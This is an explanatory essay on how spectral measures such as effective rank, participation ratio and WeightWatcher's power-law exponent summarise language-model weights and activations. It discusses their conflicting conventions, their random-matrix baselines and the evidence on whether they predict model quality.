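# What representation geometry and spectral measures reveal about how language models encode information

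## The matrices inside a language model and how their spectra are summarised

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To do this, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each piece of the text. Representation geometry is the study of how these vectors are arranged, including how far apart they are, which way they spread and how many directions they occupy. Much of the work relies on spectra. A spectrum is a sorted list of numbers, one per direction, that gives either how strongly a matrix stretches that direction or how widely a set of vectors spreads along it.

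Spectral measures are popular largely because they take little compute and need no labelled test data. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed one for choosing between image models, and researchers now compute similar measures on language models during and after training. It is less clear how these measures relate to prediction. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so we might expect their representations to be organised for prediction, but that can mean at least three different things, and a spectrum is more informative about some of them than others.

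### From a token to a probability

A tokeniser splits the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. If "cabinet" is a single token, the model looks up its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of d numbers for each vocabulary entry, where d is the model's width. That row is the token's starting vector. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for models that generate text, each position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones.

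The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer l makes two additions to it:

x(mid) = x(l−1) + attention

x(l) = x(mid) + feed-forward(x(mid))

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrices, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. This is how the information that "keys" is plural can reach the position of "cabinet". The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d.

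Each block adds its output to a token's vector, so the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A hidden state is the value of that sum at one token position after one layer.

A final normalisation follows the last layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, the more common choice in recent models, leaves out the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. (Normalisation also happens inside the layers, usually before each block, although the open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) apply it to the blocks' outputs.)

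What remains is the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The score, or logit, of a token is the dot product of its row w with the normalised hidden state h. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only differences count. For the two candidates that matter after "The keys to the cabinet", the log-odds are

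log(p(are) / p(is)) = (w(are) − w(is)) · h

and the model's choice between them depends on the hidden state only through its component along that one difference vector. Training compares the probabilities with the token that really came next. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token: 0.69 if the model gave it one half, 4.61 if it gave it one hundredth. Gradient descent adjusts all the matrices to lower the average.

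*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, an open model, with 36 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 151,936. Its unembedding matrix therefore holds about 622 million numbers and has 37 times as many rows as columns. Because it has only 4,096 columns, the logits can vary along at most 4,096 independent directions. The smaller dense models in the same family, up to 4 billion parameters, use a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a property of that matrix may reflect its use at the input as well as at the output.

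Researchers compute spectra of the attention and feed-forward weights, the unembedding, and activation matrices, which are hidden states stacked as rows. The weights are fixed after training, but an activation matrix also depends on the input texts and on which hidden states the researcher records. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) use one row per text, the hidden state of its last token. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) uses every token of 256 texts, which gives about 31,000 rows of 1,024 numbers. With one row per text, the rank of Wang's matrix could not have exceeded 256, regardless of the model.

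### Singular values, covariance and eigenvalues

Imagine all the vectors of length one, which together form a sphere. Multiply each by a matrix and the sphere becomes an ellipsoid, stretched along some axes and squashed along others. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Singular value decomposition finds them, along with the perpendicular input directions vᵢ that end up on those axes and the perpendicular output directions aᵢ in which the axes point:

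M = σ₁a₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂v₂ᵀ + …

For the unembedding, each vᵢ is a direction in hidden-state space, aᵢ is a pattern of logit increases and decreases across the vocabulary, and σᵢ is the scaling factor between them. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, computes the decomposition after folding the final normalisation's learned weights into the matrix and removing the part of the logits that all tokens share, which does not affect the softmax output. A step of length one along vᵢ then moves the logits by a distance of exactly σᵢ.

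The rows of an activation matrix can be pictured as a cloud of points in d-dimensional space. Subtracting the average row from every row centres the cloud at the origin and gives a matrix H. The covariance matrix is C = HᵀH / n, where n is the number of rows. Its eigenvectors are the axes of the cloud, longest first, and its eigenvalues λᵢ are the variances along them. The eigenvalues are all equal if the cloud is round, whereas a cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue and the rest are small.

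The eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix and the singular values σᵢ of the centred matrix H are related by λᵢ = σᵢ² / n, so either list can be computed from the other. Most of the confusion further on comes from the square in this formula.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", so one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and the model would behave as before. The 17th number in a hidden state therefore need not mean anything by itself. Singular values and eigenvalues do not change under rotation, which is a good reason to work with spectra instead of raw coordinates.

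### Four summaries of a spectrum

Two lists of 4,096 eigenvalues are hard to compare, so most papers reduce each list to one number. The first step is usually to turn the eigenvalues into shares of the total variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

Effective rank comes from signal processing. Ordinary rank counts the non-zero singular values, so it moves in whole steps, and minimising it is generally impracticable. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a real-valued extension, which treats a normalised spectrum as a probability distribution and exponentiates its entropy:

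effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank equals 1 when a single direction carries all the variance and d when all d directions carry equal variance. Del Giudice (2020), whose examples come from personality psychology, interprets such a measure as the number of perpendicular dimensions of equal variance that would be equivalent to the spread in the data. Data with an effective rank of 40 can therefore vary along more than 40 directions, with some carrying more variance than others.

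The participation ratio squares the shares instead of taking their logarithms:

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares the participation ratio with the effective rank and shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank. The two measures are the same when all nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

Stable rank is more common for weight matrices. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For a centred activation matrix, this equals the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest one, or 1 / p₁, where p₁ is the largest eigenvalue's share of the sum. The other eigenvalues affect stable rank only through their total.

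Suppose a cloud of points in four dimensions has covariance eigenvalues 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to one. Their entropy is 0.940, with 0.250 from the largest eigenvalue and 0.230 from each of the others, and its exponential is 2.56. The squared eigenvalues sum to 0.52, and the reciprocal of that sum is 1.92.

| Summary | How it treats the spectrum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | counts non-zero eigenvalues | 4 |
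| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | 2.56 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 1.92 |
| Trace over largest eigenvalue | 1 / p₁ | 1.43 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | same entropy formula, on √λᵢ / Σ √λⱼ | 3.58 |

*Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes a family of effective ranks built on Hill numbers, which derive from Rényi entropy. For eigenvalue shares pᵢ, the family is (Σ pᵢˢ) raised to the power 1/(1−s). Setting s to 2 gives the participation ratio, letting s approach 1 gives the effective rank, and letting s grow without limit gives 1 / p₁. A larger s gives less weight to small directions, which is why the first four rows are in descending order. The choice of summary therefore determines how much the tail of the spectrum counts, and papers seldom justify that choice.

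The choice of summary measure can affect how striking a result looks. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) computes participation ratios for what it calls "prediction-proximal" subspaces in 18 models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. The ratios average 3.97 for instruction-tuned models and 4.87 for base models, and they do not increase with model width. The lack of a trend with width is more interesting than the low averages, which are partly due to the choice of measure. An effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues would have been equal or higher.

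The spectral exponent describes the shape of the decay and not a count of directions. If the eigenvalues follow a power law in their rank i,

λᵢ ≈ c · i^(−α)

then a plot of log λᵢ against log i is a straight line with slope −α. Li and colleagues fit this to hidden-state covariances and read a larger α as variance packed into fewer directions. They note one convenience: unlike effective rank, the exponent does not change with the width of the model. It has its own traps, though. Eigenvalues of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 have an exponent of 1, but the corresponding singular values, being square roots, have an exponent of 1/2. The range of ranks matters at least as much. A straight-line fit to the four eigenvalues in the worked example gives an exponent of about 1.4 over all four ranks and exactly 0 over ranks two to four. That spectrum is not a power law at all, and the fitting procedure returns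 a number regardless.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports two other summaries of weight matrices. One is the spectral gap, (σ₁ − σ₂) / σ₁, which is 0.62 in the worked example, and the other is a threshold rank, which counts the singular values above 0.1. Of the summaries here, only the threshold rank depends on the matrix's scale, so multiplying the whole matrix by ten can raise it but doesn't change the ratios and entropies.

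### The same name for two different numbers

The last row of the table is the most concerning because the effective rank of the same cloud is 2.56 when the entropy is computed over eigenvalues and 3.58 when it is computed over singular values. Taking square roots of the eigenvalues flattens the spectrum, so for a given centred matrix the singular-value figure is never smaller than the eigenvalue figure.

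Papers use both conventions and cite Roy and Vetterli for each. Garrido and colleagues, Shivagunde and colleagues, and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) normalise singular values; the last of these averages the result over batches of tokens. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, a study of 108 small models, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) use the singular values of the unembedding matrix, then divide the result by the largest rank the matrix could have, so that their figure lies between 0 and 1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and Li and colleagues normalise covariance eigenvalues instead. Li and colleagues call the result RankMe, although Garrido and colleagues gave that name to the singular-value version.

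No fixed factor converts an effective rank computed from eigenvalues into one computed from singular values, and the two conventions can even order the same clouds differently. The worked example has an effective rank of 2.56 by eigenvalues and 3.58 by singular values. A second cloud, with eigenvalues 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, has an effective rank of 3.00 under either convention, so it is higher-dimensional than the worked example by eigenvalues but lower-dimensional by singular values.

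The two versions can differ greatly on a real model. Wang measured Qwen3-0.6B, which has a width of 1,024, as its developers released it. At layer 14 of 28, the eigenvalue version gives 1.06 and the singular-value version gives 120.13. A single direction carries 99.5% of the variance at that layer because of massive activations, which are a few hidden-state entries of extreme size. Squaring the singular values makes that direction dominate the eigenvalue version. When Wang rescales each token's vector to the same root mean square before computing the covariance, the eigenvalue version rises to 308.96.

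At the last layer, the top direction holds only 13.4% of the variance, but correctly computed measures of how many dimensions the layer uses still differ widely. Wang reports 192.90 from eigenvalues and 770.63 from singular values. The 13.4% share implies that the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is about 7.5, and that the participation ratio is at most 56.

Measures can also disagree because of centring. The original RankMe keeps the average row, while a covariance subtracts it. Before fine-tuning, this makes little difference at layer 14 (120.13 with the mean, 121.24 without). But when Wang fine-tuned the model at 15 times the normal learning rate, RankMe fell in all three runs with the mean left in and rose in two of them with the mean removed. In those two runs, whether dimensionality went up or down depends on a preprocessing step that Wang notes is rarely reported in implementations.

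The measures are still useful within one study that uses one matrix and one convention, because a change in effective rank then reflects a real change in the spectrum. Garrido and colleagues gave similar advice for their own measure, which they recommend only for comparing different runs of the same training method. Comparing published values across papers is close to meaningless without knowing the conventions behind them.

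### Three meanings of "organised for prediction"

The weakest claim is decodability, which means that a simple method can recover the information needed for the prediction from the hidden state. Researchers test this with a probe, typically a linear classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then score the probe on examples it has not seen.

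Readout alignment, a stronger claim about distances, holds when hidden states differ mainly along directions that the unembedding turns into differences between logits. A readout subspace is spanned by a chosen set of these directions, and the hidden states are aligned with it if they vary widely along those directions.

The remaining claim is causal. To test it, researchers change the hidden state's position, run the rest of the computation, and check whether the next-token probabilities change. They usually measure this change with the KL divergence between the distribution p before the intervention and the distribution p′ after it, Σ p log(p / p′), which is zero when the two are identical.

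A model's hidden states can contain information that its output does not yet use. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this in the Pythia models, an open family with saved checkpoints from throughout training. After 512 training steps, a linear probe on the final hidden states of Pythia-6.9B identifies subject number almost perfectly, yet the model's own choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" is still at chance. The probe can use any direction that separates singular from plural. In the log-odds formula above, however, the model's choice depends on the hidden state only through the difference between the unembedding rows for the two verb forms, and at that stage this difference is not yet aligned with such a direction. He, Shen and colleagues call such information "available" but not yet "natively expressed".

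He and colleagues also decoded single hidden states with unembeddings from different checkpoints. For "The keys to the cabinet", they took the hidden state of Pythia-1B at step 1,000. "Is" scores higher under the unembedding from the same step, while "are" scores higher under the one from the end of training. Over a set of similar sentences, switching to the final unembedding raises accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. This result is less secure than the probe's, because accuracy dropped to 0.566 when they first rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible. The gain therefore depends on how the two matrices are oriented relative to each other, and can't be explained simply by the final unembedding being a better decoder of the same state.

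Fully trained models also hold information that does not directly affect the readout. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) uses the unembedding rows for the digits 0 to 9 to split a 22-dimensional subspace that carries numerical values. Nine dimensions contain all the coupling to those digits, and the geometry of the numbers from 0 to 99 survives in the other thirteen. Later layers may still convert the information in those thirteen dimensions into something the unembedding can use, so the lack of coupling applies only to the direct path from the layer studied.

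The distance a change moves the logits also doesn't always match its effect on the prediction. Xu finds that changing the final hidden state along the directions the unembedding amplifies least moves the logits less than random changes of the same length do, but alters the prediction several times as much on average.

Spectra alone cannot determine readout alignment, because two models can have the same spectra but read from different directions. Consider two models whose hidden states have variance 9 along a first axis and variance 1 along a second, with the two coordinates independent. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. In the first model, their unembedding rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the log-odds of A over B are twice the first coordinate. In the second model, the rows are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the log-odds are twice the second coordinate.

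The eigenvalues are 9 and 1 in both models, so the summaries computed from them are also the same. Effective rank is 1.38 from eigenvalues and 1.75 from singular values, the participation ratio is 1.22, and the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is 1.11. Adding the spectrum of the unembedding does not distinguish the models either, because its singular values are √2 and 0 in both. Yet the log-odds have a variance of 36 in the model that uses the wide axis and 4 in the model that uses the narrow one.

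Suppose the correct token is A whenever the first coordinate is positive. A probe can recover the answer from either model's hidden states, but only the model with the wide-axis readout gets every case right. The other performs at chance. Moving a hidden state any distance along the wide axis doesn't change this second model's prediction, while a short move along the narrow axis can reverse it.

The example works because a spectrum records the lengths of a cloud's axes but not their directions. As Elhage and colleagues observed, rotating the hidden states together with all the matrices that write to or read from them doesn't change the model's predictions. Rotating only the hidden states also preserves every eigenvalue, but it can ruin the predictions. A measure of readout alignment therefore has to compare the directions of the cloud's axes with those the unembedding uses. It could, for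 example, be the share of the variance along the unembedding's direction, which is 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. It also needs a null baseline, the value expected when there is no special relationship, which is 0.5 for a randomly chosen direction in this plane. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* bases a measure on the same idea, comparing the readout subspace of a full-sized unembedding with random subspaces of equal size.

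## Spectra of weight matrices

The natural null baseline for a trained weight matrix's spectrum is its spectrum before training. Weights start as random numbers, and mathematicians have known since the 1960s what the spectrum of a large random matrix looks like, so departures from that shape show where training has changed the matrix. Researchers use these departures to locate what a model has learned, and some use them to judge how good a model is without running it.

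### The random-matrix baseline

Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is no larger than n, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values fall between

ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and ν₊ = s(√n + √m)

Within that range they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives their density at ν as

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m s² ν)

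The range of a random matrix's singular values depends strongly on the matrix's proportions. With s = 0.02, a matrix of 4,096 by 1,024 (a common size for a feed-forward matrix in a model of width 1,024) has singular values from 0.64 to 1.92. In a square matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, they run from 0 to 1.28 and are densest near zero. The edges of these ranges are sharp. According to *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix fluctuates around the upper edge by an amount on the order of M^(−2/3), where M is the number of eigenvalues. That is about 1% for M = 1,024, so chance does not explain a singular value well outside the range.

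Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared three trained transformers with this baseline: BERT (an early Google model that fills in masked words), Pythia-410M and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They set s for each matrix from its trained entries because some matrices had shrunk during training. In all three models, the query matrices, which help set the attention weights, have large outliers. The attention-output matrices, which write the heads' results back to the residual stream, stay close to the random curve.

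Staats and colleagues tested whether outliers are connected to the text or are only a by-product of optimisation. For each singular direction on a matrix's input side, they found the largest dot product with any principal axis of the hidden states that enter the matrix. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, this overlap exceeds 0.5 for outliers, while random directions in the same 768-dimensional space would give a little over 0.1. The overlap is considerably lower inside the Marchenko–Pastur range. The outlying directions have therefore adapted to the data, but only in the sense that they follow how the layer's inputs vary. The test doesn't show whether they are related to the directions the unembedding uses.

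A matrix with a random-looking spectrum can still be important to the network. In a side experiment on small image classifiers, Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers at their random starting values and trained the rest. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained one. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of their sum was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers dropped to chance because its later layers had learned to rely on fine details of the random layers' output.

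### Small singular values inside the blocks

Outliers can also lie below the random range, at least in matrices that are not square. The singular values of a rectangular random matrix all start well above zero, so one that training shrinks relative to the others can stand out. It would not stand out in a square matrix, where some singular values are close to zero even before training. Staats and colleagues found low outliers in the feed-forward matrices of Pythia and BERT, and their directions again had raised overlap with the axes of the input. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values begin to line up with those axes within the first 1,000 updates, while those with the smallest values do so only late in pretraining.

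To find out whether the small values matter, they sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. Deleting the top tenth raises perplexity a lot for every type. For query, key and value matrices, the increase gets smaller as the deleted values do. For feed-forward matrices, however, deleting the bottom tenth raises perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle. Compressing these matrices in the textbook way, by dropping the smallest singular values first, would therefore remove something the model uses.

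One earlier group found small singular values essential, while another found that models improved without them. Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. When they deleted the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed within the spread of five runs, but it fell sharply when they deleted the values after fine-tuning.

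They also warn that pruning could strip a model of its alignment training, but they did not test this and are extrapolating from one BERT model and one question set. The deletions give causal evidence, since changing the weights changed the predictions. But the change passes through every later layer, so it reveals little about how the final hidden states interact with the unembedding. Xu's result concerns the small directions of the unembedding itself.

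### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argue that a random bulk with a few outliers describes only the early or weak stages of learning. On their account, the whole upper part of a well-trained layer's spectrum stretches into a long tail, whose shape measures how well the layer has learned. They call this heavy-tailed self-regularisation because the structure seems to arise from training, without any explicit penalty. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) describes six phases, from "random-like" through "bulk+spikes" and "heavy-tailed" to "rank-collapse", and links smaller training batches to the later phases.

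An open-source program, WeightWatcher, carries out the measurement. For a layer's weight matrix W with N rows, it takes the eigenvalues of WᵀW / N. It then assumes that above some cutoff λ₀ the density of eigenvalues follows a power law, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α). If k eigenvalues lie above the cutoff, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the exponent is

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀)

The program tries many cutoffs and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying the matrix by a constant leaves α unchanged.

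This α differs from the spectral exponent of hidden-state covariances, which is also written α but describes how eigenvalues fall with their rank. If the eigenvalue density has exponent α, the i-th largest eigenvalue falls as i^(−1/(α−1)), so WeightWatcher values of 2, 3 and 6 correspond to rank exponents of 1, 1/2 and 1/5. A spectrum dominated by a few large eigenvalues therefore has a small α in WeightWatcher but a large rank exponent.

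Martin and Hinrichs report that the power-law exponent falls between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks. They treat 2 as ideal, lower values as a sign of overfitting, and values above 6 as only weakly heavy-tailed. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) uses a narrower healthy range of 2 to 4 and counts anything higher as under-trained, so a layer at 5 would be acceptable to Martin and Hinrichs but under-trained by this standard. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) gives the narrower range some support, reporting that 70–80% of nearly 10,000 weight matrices fall between 2 and 4.

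The method became popular for its claimed ability to rank models without any data. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) analysed hundreds of public models. Its main measure, weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages over layers. In a series of 19 image classifiers, weighted alpha accounts for 89% of the variance in test error, against 74% for the largest eigenvalues alone. In a series of six, the largest eigenvalues alone do better, at 98% against 92%. Every measure tested ranks the models perfectly in two further series, but this mostly reflects their small size, since one contains five models and the other four.

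### The exponent on language models

Developers use the exponent in practice. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes running WeightWatcher on every checkpoint from the model's preference training to look for over- or under-trained layers and to help choose between versions. Using the exponent this way does not test whether it is reliable.

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with versions that replace LayerNorm with a function that bounds the activations. At the largest scale, with 118 million training tokens, 92.2% of the modified model's layers have α below 6, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary model. The modified model is clearly healthier by WeightWatcher's standard, but its validation loss is 27.9% higher.

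The best recent case for data-free measurement comes from Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, a group that includes Mahoney. They start from the marginal likelihood, a Bayesian score for how well a network's features explain the training targets once one averages over all possible final-layer weights. If the final layer fits the targets exactly, with the smallest weights that will do so, the score depends on the data only through terms that cancel between models with the same training set. With the regularisation set to its best value, what remains is

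free energy = constant + ½ log(arithmetic mean of eigenvalues / geometric mean of eigenvalues)

where the eigenvalues are those of the final layer's WᵀW, or of WWᵀ when that matrix is the smaller one. Lower is better. Across six Pythia models the rank correlation between free energy and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, is −0.66. Across six Qwen3.5 models it is −0.77 with accuracy on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro.

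Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach 0.89 in absolute value to pass the usual 5% significance test. The models in each family also differ in size, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not strictly allow comparisons between models of different width. They found much higher correlations when they followed Pythia-1B (0.986) and Pythia-12B (0.965) through training. However, they set the regularisation for those curves using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so the measure was no longer data-free. Almost any quantity that drifts steadily during training will also correlate with a falling loss.

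The formula also seems to conflict with the paper's title, because the ratio of the two means is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which is the opposite of a heavy tail. Wilson and colleagues address this by fitting a two-parameter family of spectra and showing that the free energy has an optimum at an intermediate heaviness. This claim differs from "heavier is better" and is easier to defend.

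### Untrained layers in working models

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, object to the whole approach because a measure of quality should give the same score to any two networks that compute the same function. When two layers have a ReLU between them, which sets negative values to zero, multiplying the first matrix by a positive number b and dividing the second by b leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling changes the largest eigenvalue of each layer, and also weighted alpha whenever the two layers have different exponents. Only scale-free measures such as α avoid this problem.

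To test α, they replaced trained layers with random ones, because many networks tolerate this for some of their layers. In GPT-2, they replaced one layer's weights at a time with random numbers, ten times per layer, and found a rank correlation of −0.038 between the layer's new α and the model's performance. In Pythia-1B, they reset single matrices to their values from before training. Resetting the matrix that holds an attention block's query, key and value weights lowered next-token accuracy from 47.7% to an average of 42.2%, and the reset matrix had a mean α of 29. No reset matrix had an α between 2 and 6.

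A model whose score drops by more than five points no longer computes quite the same function, and resetting the first feed-forward matrix lowers the score by over 14 points. There is also a reasonable defense of the exponent α, which is that it correctly marks the reset layers as untrained, and the model still works because the residual stream carries information past them. On this view, α describes individual layers correctly but is little help in assessing the model as a whole, which is what WeightWatcher users want to do.

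α is unreliable even as a test of whether a layer has been trained. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 random 512 by 512 matrices, and 16.6% had an α in the healthy range of 2 to 6. They also trained three groups of small digit classifiers, holding every layer's singular values fixed so that α stayed between 2 and 6, 10 and 12, or 18 and 20. Fixing the singular values lowered accuracy by several points compared with unconstrained networks, and by about the same amount in all three groups, including the one in the healthy range.

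Their clearest result does not depend on thresholds. In 100 six-layer digit classifiers, they reset the third layer either to its own starting values, which lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on average, or to fresh random values from the same distribution, which lowered it by 86.6. Both replacements are random matrices of the same kind, with the same range of exponents. They differ in their directions, and the other layers had been trained with one particular random matrix and could not use another. Stable rank and an entropy of the spectrum, which they also tested, did not distinguish the two cases, and no other summary of the spectrum could have.

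Researchers also dispute whether the spectra follow power laws at all. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the fits generally poor. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) directly compared fits on transformer weights and could not reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail, but it keeps the power law as a reasonable choice. Martin and Hinrichs say that researchers who earlier failed to find power laws probably did not choose the cutoff and the exponent together. They also note that real spectra often have two cutoffs that fit almost equally well. The choice of cutoff matters because moving the ends of the fitted range can change the exponent while barely changing the actual concentration of the spectrum, as *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) points out.

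### The softmax bottleneck

The unembedding is a better place to look for a link between spectrum and prediction, because we know what it does. It has only d columns, so a matrix of logits with one row per context has rank at most d. The softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by subtracting one number from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities of language form a matrix of rank above d + 1, no setting of the weights can reproduce them in every context, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

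Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, tested how far the rank of a language model's output layer can be reduced before performance suffers. They froze several large models and trained new output layers with limited rank. Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also built tables of next-token probabilities from counts of five-word sequences in text, and measured how many dimensions are needed to approximate such a table. One or two thousand dimensions halve the error, but it becomes negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. Since the models' performance holds up at much lower ranks, they evidently need only a rough approximation.

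Godey and colleagues connect the bottleneck to saturation, a fault in the small Pythia models. Late in training, the loss of models up to 410 million parameters stops falling and starts to rise. Pythia-160M scores 79.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last. The unembedding changes at roughly the same time. Its singular values grow more equal until the spectrum is nearly flat, and then a single large value abruptly comes to dominate. They conclude that saturation occurs because the small width gives the model too few directions, which makes its representations degenerate.

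The experiments that limit the output layer's rank are interventions, so they show that a narrow output layer reduces performance. The evidence that links the spectrum's collapse to the rising loss is weaker, because the two were only observed to happen at the same time, in one family of models with the same architecture and training recipe.

### 108 models with varied training

To break that coincidence, Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models in the style of OLMo, an open model family, at six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, with widths from 64 to 768. Each size has 18 versions, which differ in batch size (the number of text sequences per update), weight decay (a rule that steadily shrinks the weights), learning rate, how far the learning rate falls by the end of training, and the number of training tokens, from 8 to 128 billion. They tracked the unembedding's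 singular-value effective rank as a share of its maximum.

Across all the models, higher effective rank goes with lower loss (rank correlation −0.70), but models of the same size and similar loss can have very different effective ranks. The range is 40% to 80% of the maximum for 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and 10% to 80% for 4-million-parameter models with a loss near 6.5. Little of the correlation remains once Kulkarni and colleagues control for the training settings, though they report it as −0.130 in one place and −0.261 in another. Adding effective rank also does not improve predictions of loss from model size, compute and token count.

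The reason is that the training settings move effective rank and loss separately:

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | worse for the smallest models, often better for larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | changes little | better for small models, worse for larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | rises | rises |
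| More tokens, with larger batches | rises | falls |

The random-matrix baseline helps interpret the first row. An untrained unembedding with 50,304 rows and 768 columns has singular values that all lie within about 12% of their centre, so its effective rank is more than 99% of the maximum. A high effective rank therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything. In the batch-size comparison, every model saw 8 billion tokens, or about 122,000 updates at the smallest batch size and 7,600 at the largest. The rank may be higher at large batch sizes partly because the matrix has moved less from its starting point. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly suggest that very large batches can leave an unembedding resembling a random one. The last row also needs caution because the runs with more tokens used larger batches, which raise the rank by themselves.

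A saturation experiment compared Pythia-14M with a 14-million-parameter OLMo model trained to match it in everything except the arrangement of attention and feed-forward blocks, which run one after the other in OLMo and side by side in Pythia. Pythia-14M's loss rises near the end of training as its effective rank drops sharply, but the OLMo model shows neither change. Both models have the same width and therefore the same softmax bottleneck, so a narrow output is not enough to cause saturation.

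That pair doesn't separate collapse from rising loss, since the OLMo model has neither. Kulkarni and colleagues separate them with another run of the same model, using 8 billion tokens and a batch size of 32. Its effective rank falls far but its loss doesn't rise, so low rank alone does not cause rising loss. However, the run was short and its collapse was gradual, while Pythia's was sudden, so a sudden collapse late in a long run could still do harm. They suspect Pythia's side-by-side blocks and note that the largest singular value of its unembedding is much higher than in their own models, but have not tested either explanation.

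Collapse does hurt performance when a model is compressed by quantisation. This stores weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. In the 4-million-parameter models, the loss after quantisation rises almost steadily as effective rank falls. The clearest examples are the models trained with weak weight decay, which have extremely low effective rank and perform well before quantisation but degrade severely after it. At 28 million parameters the pattern holds with a few exceptions, and at 75 million it is inconsistent. Effective rank seems to be a warning sign of fragility here in extreme cases. It did not predict how well the models learned from fine-tuning on Python code, or how much they forgot in the process.

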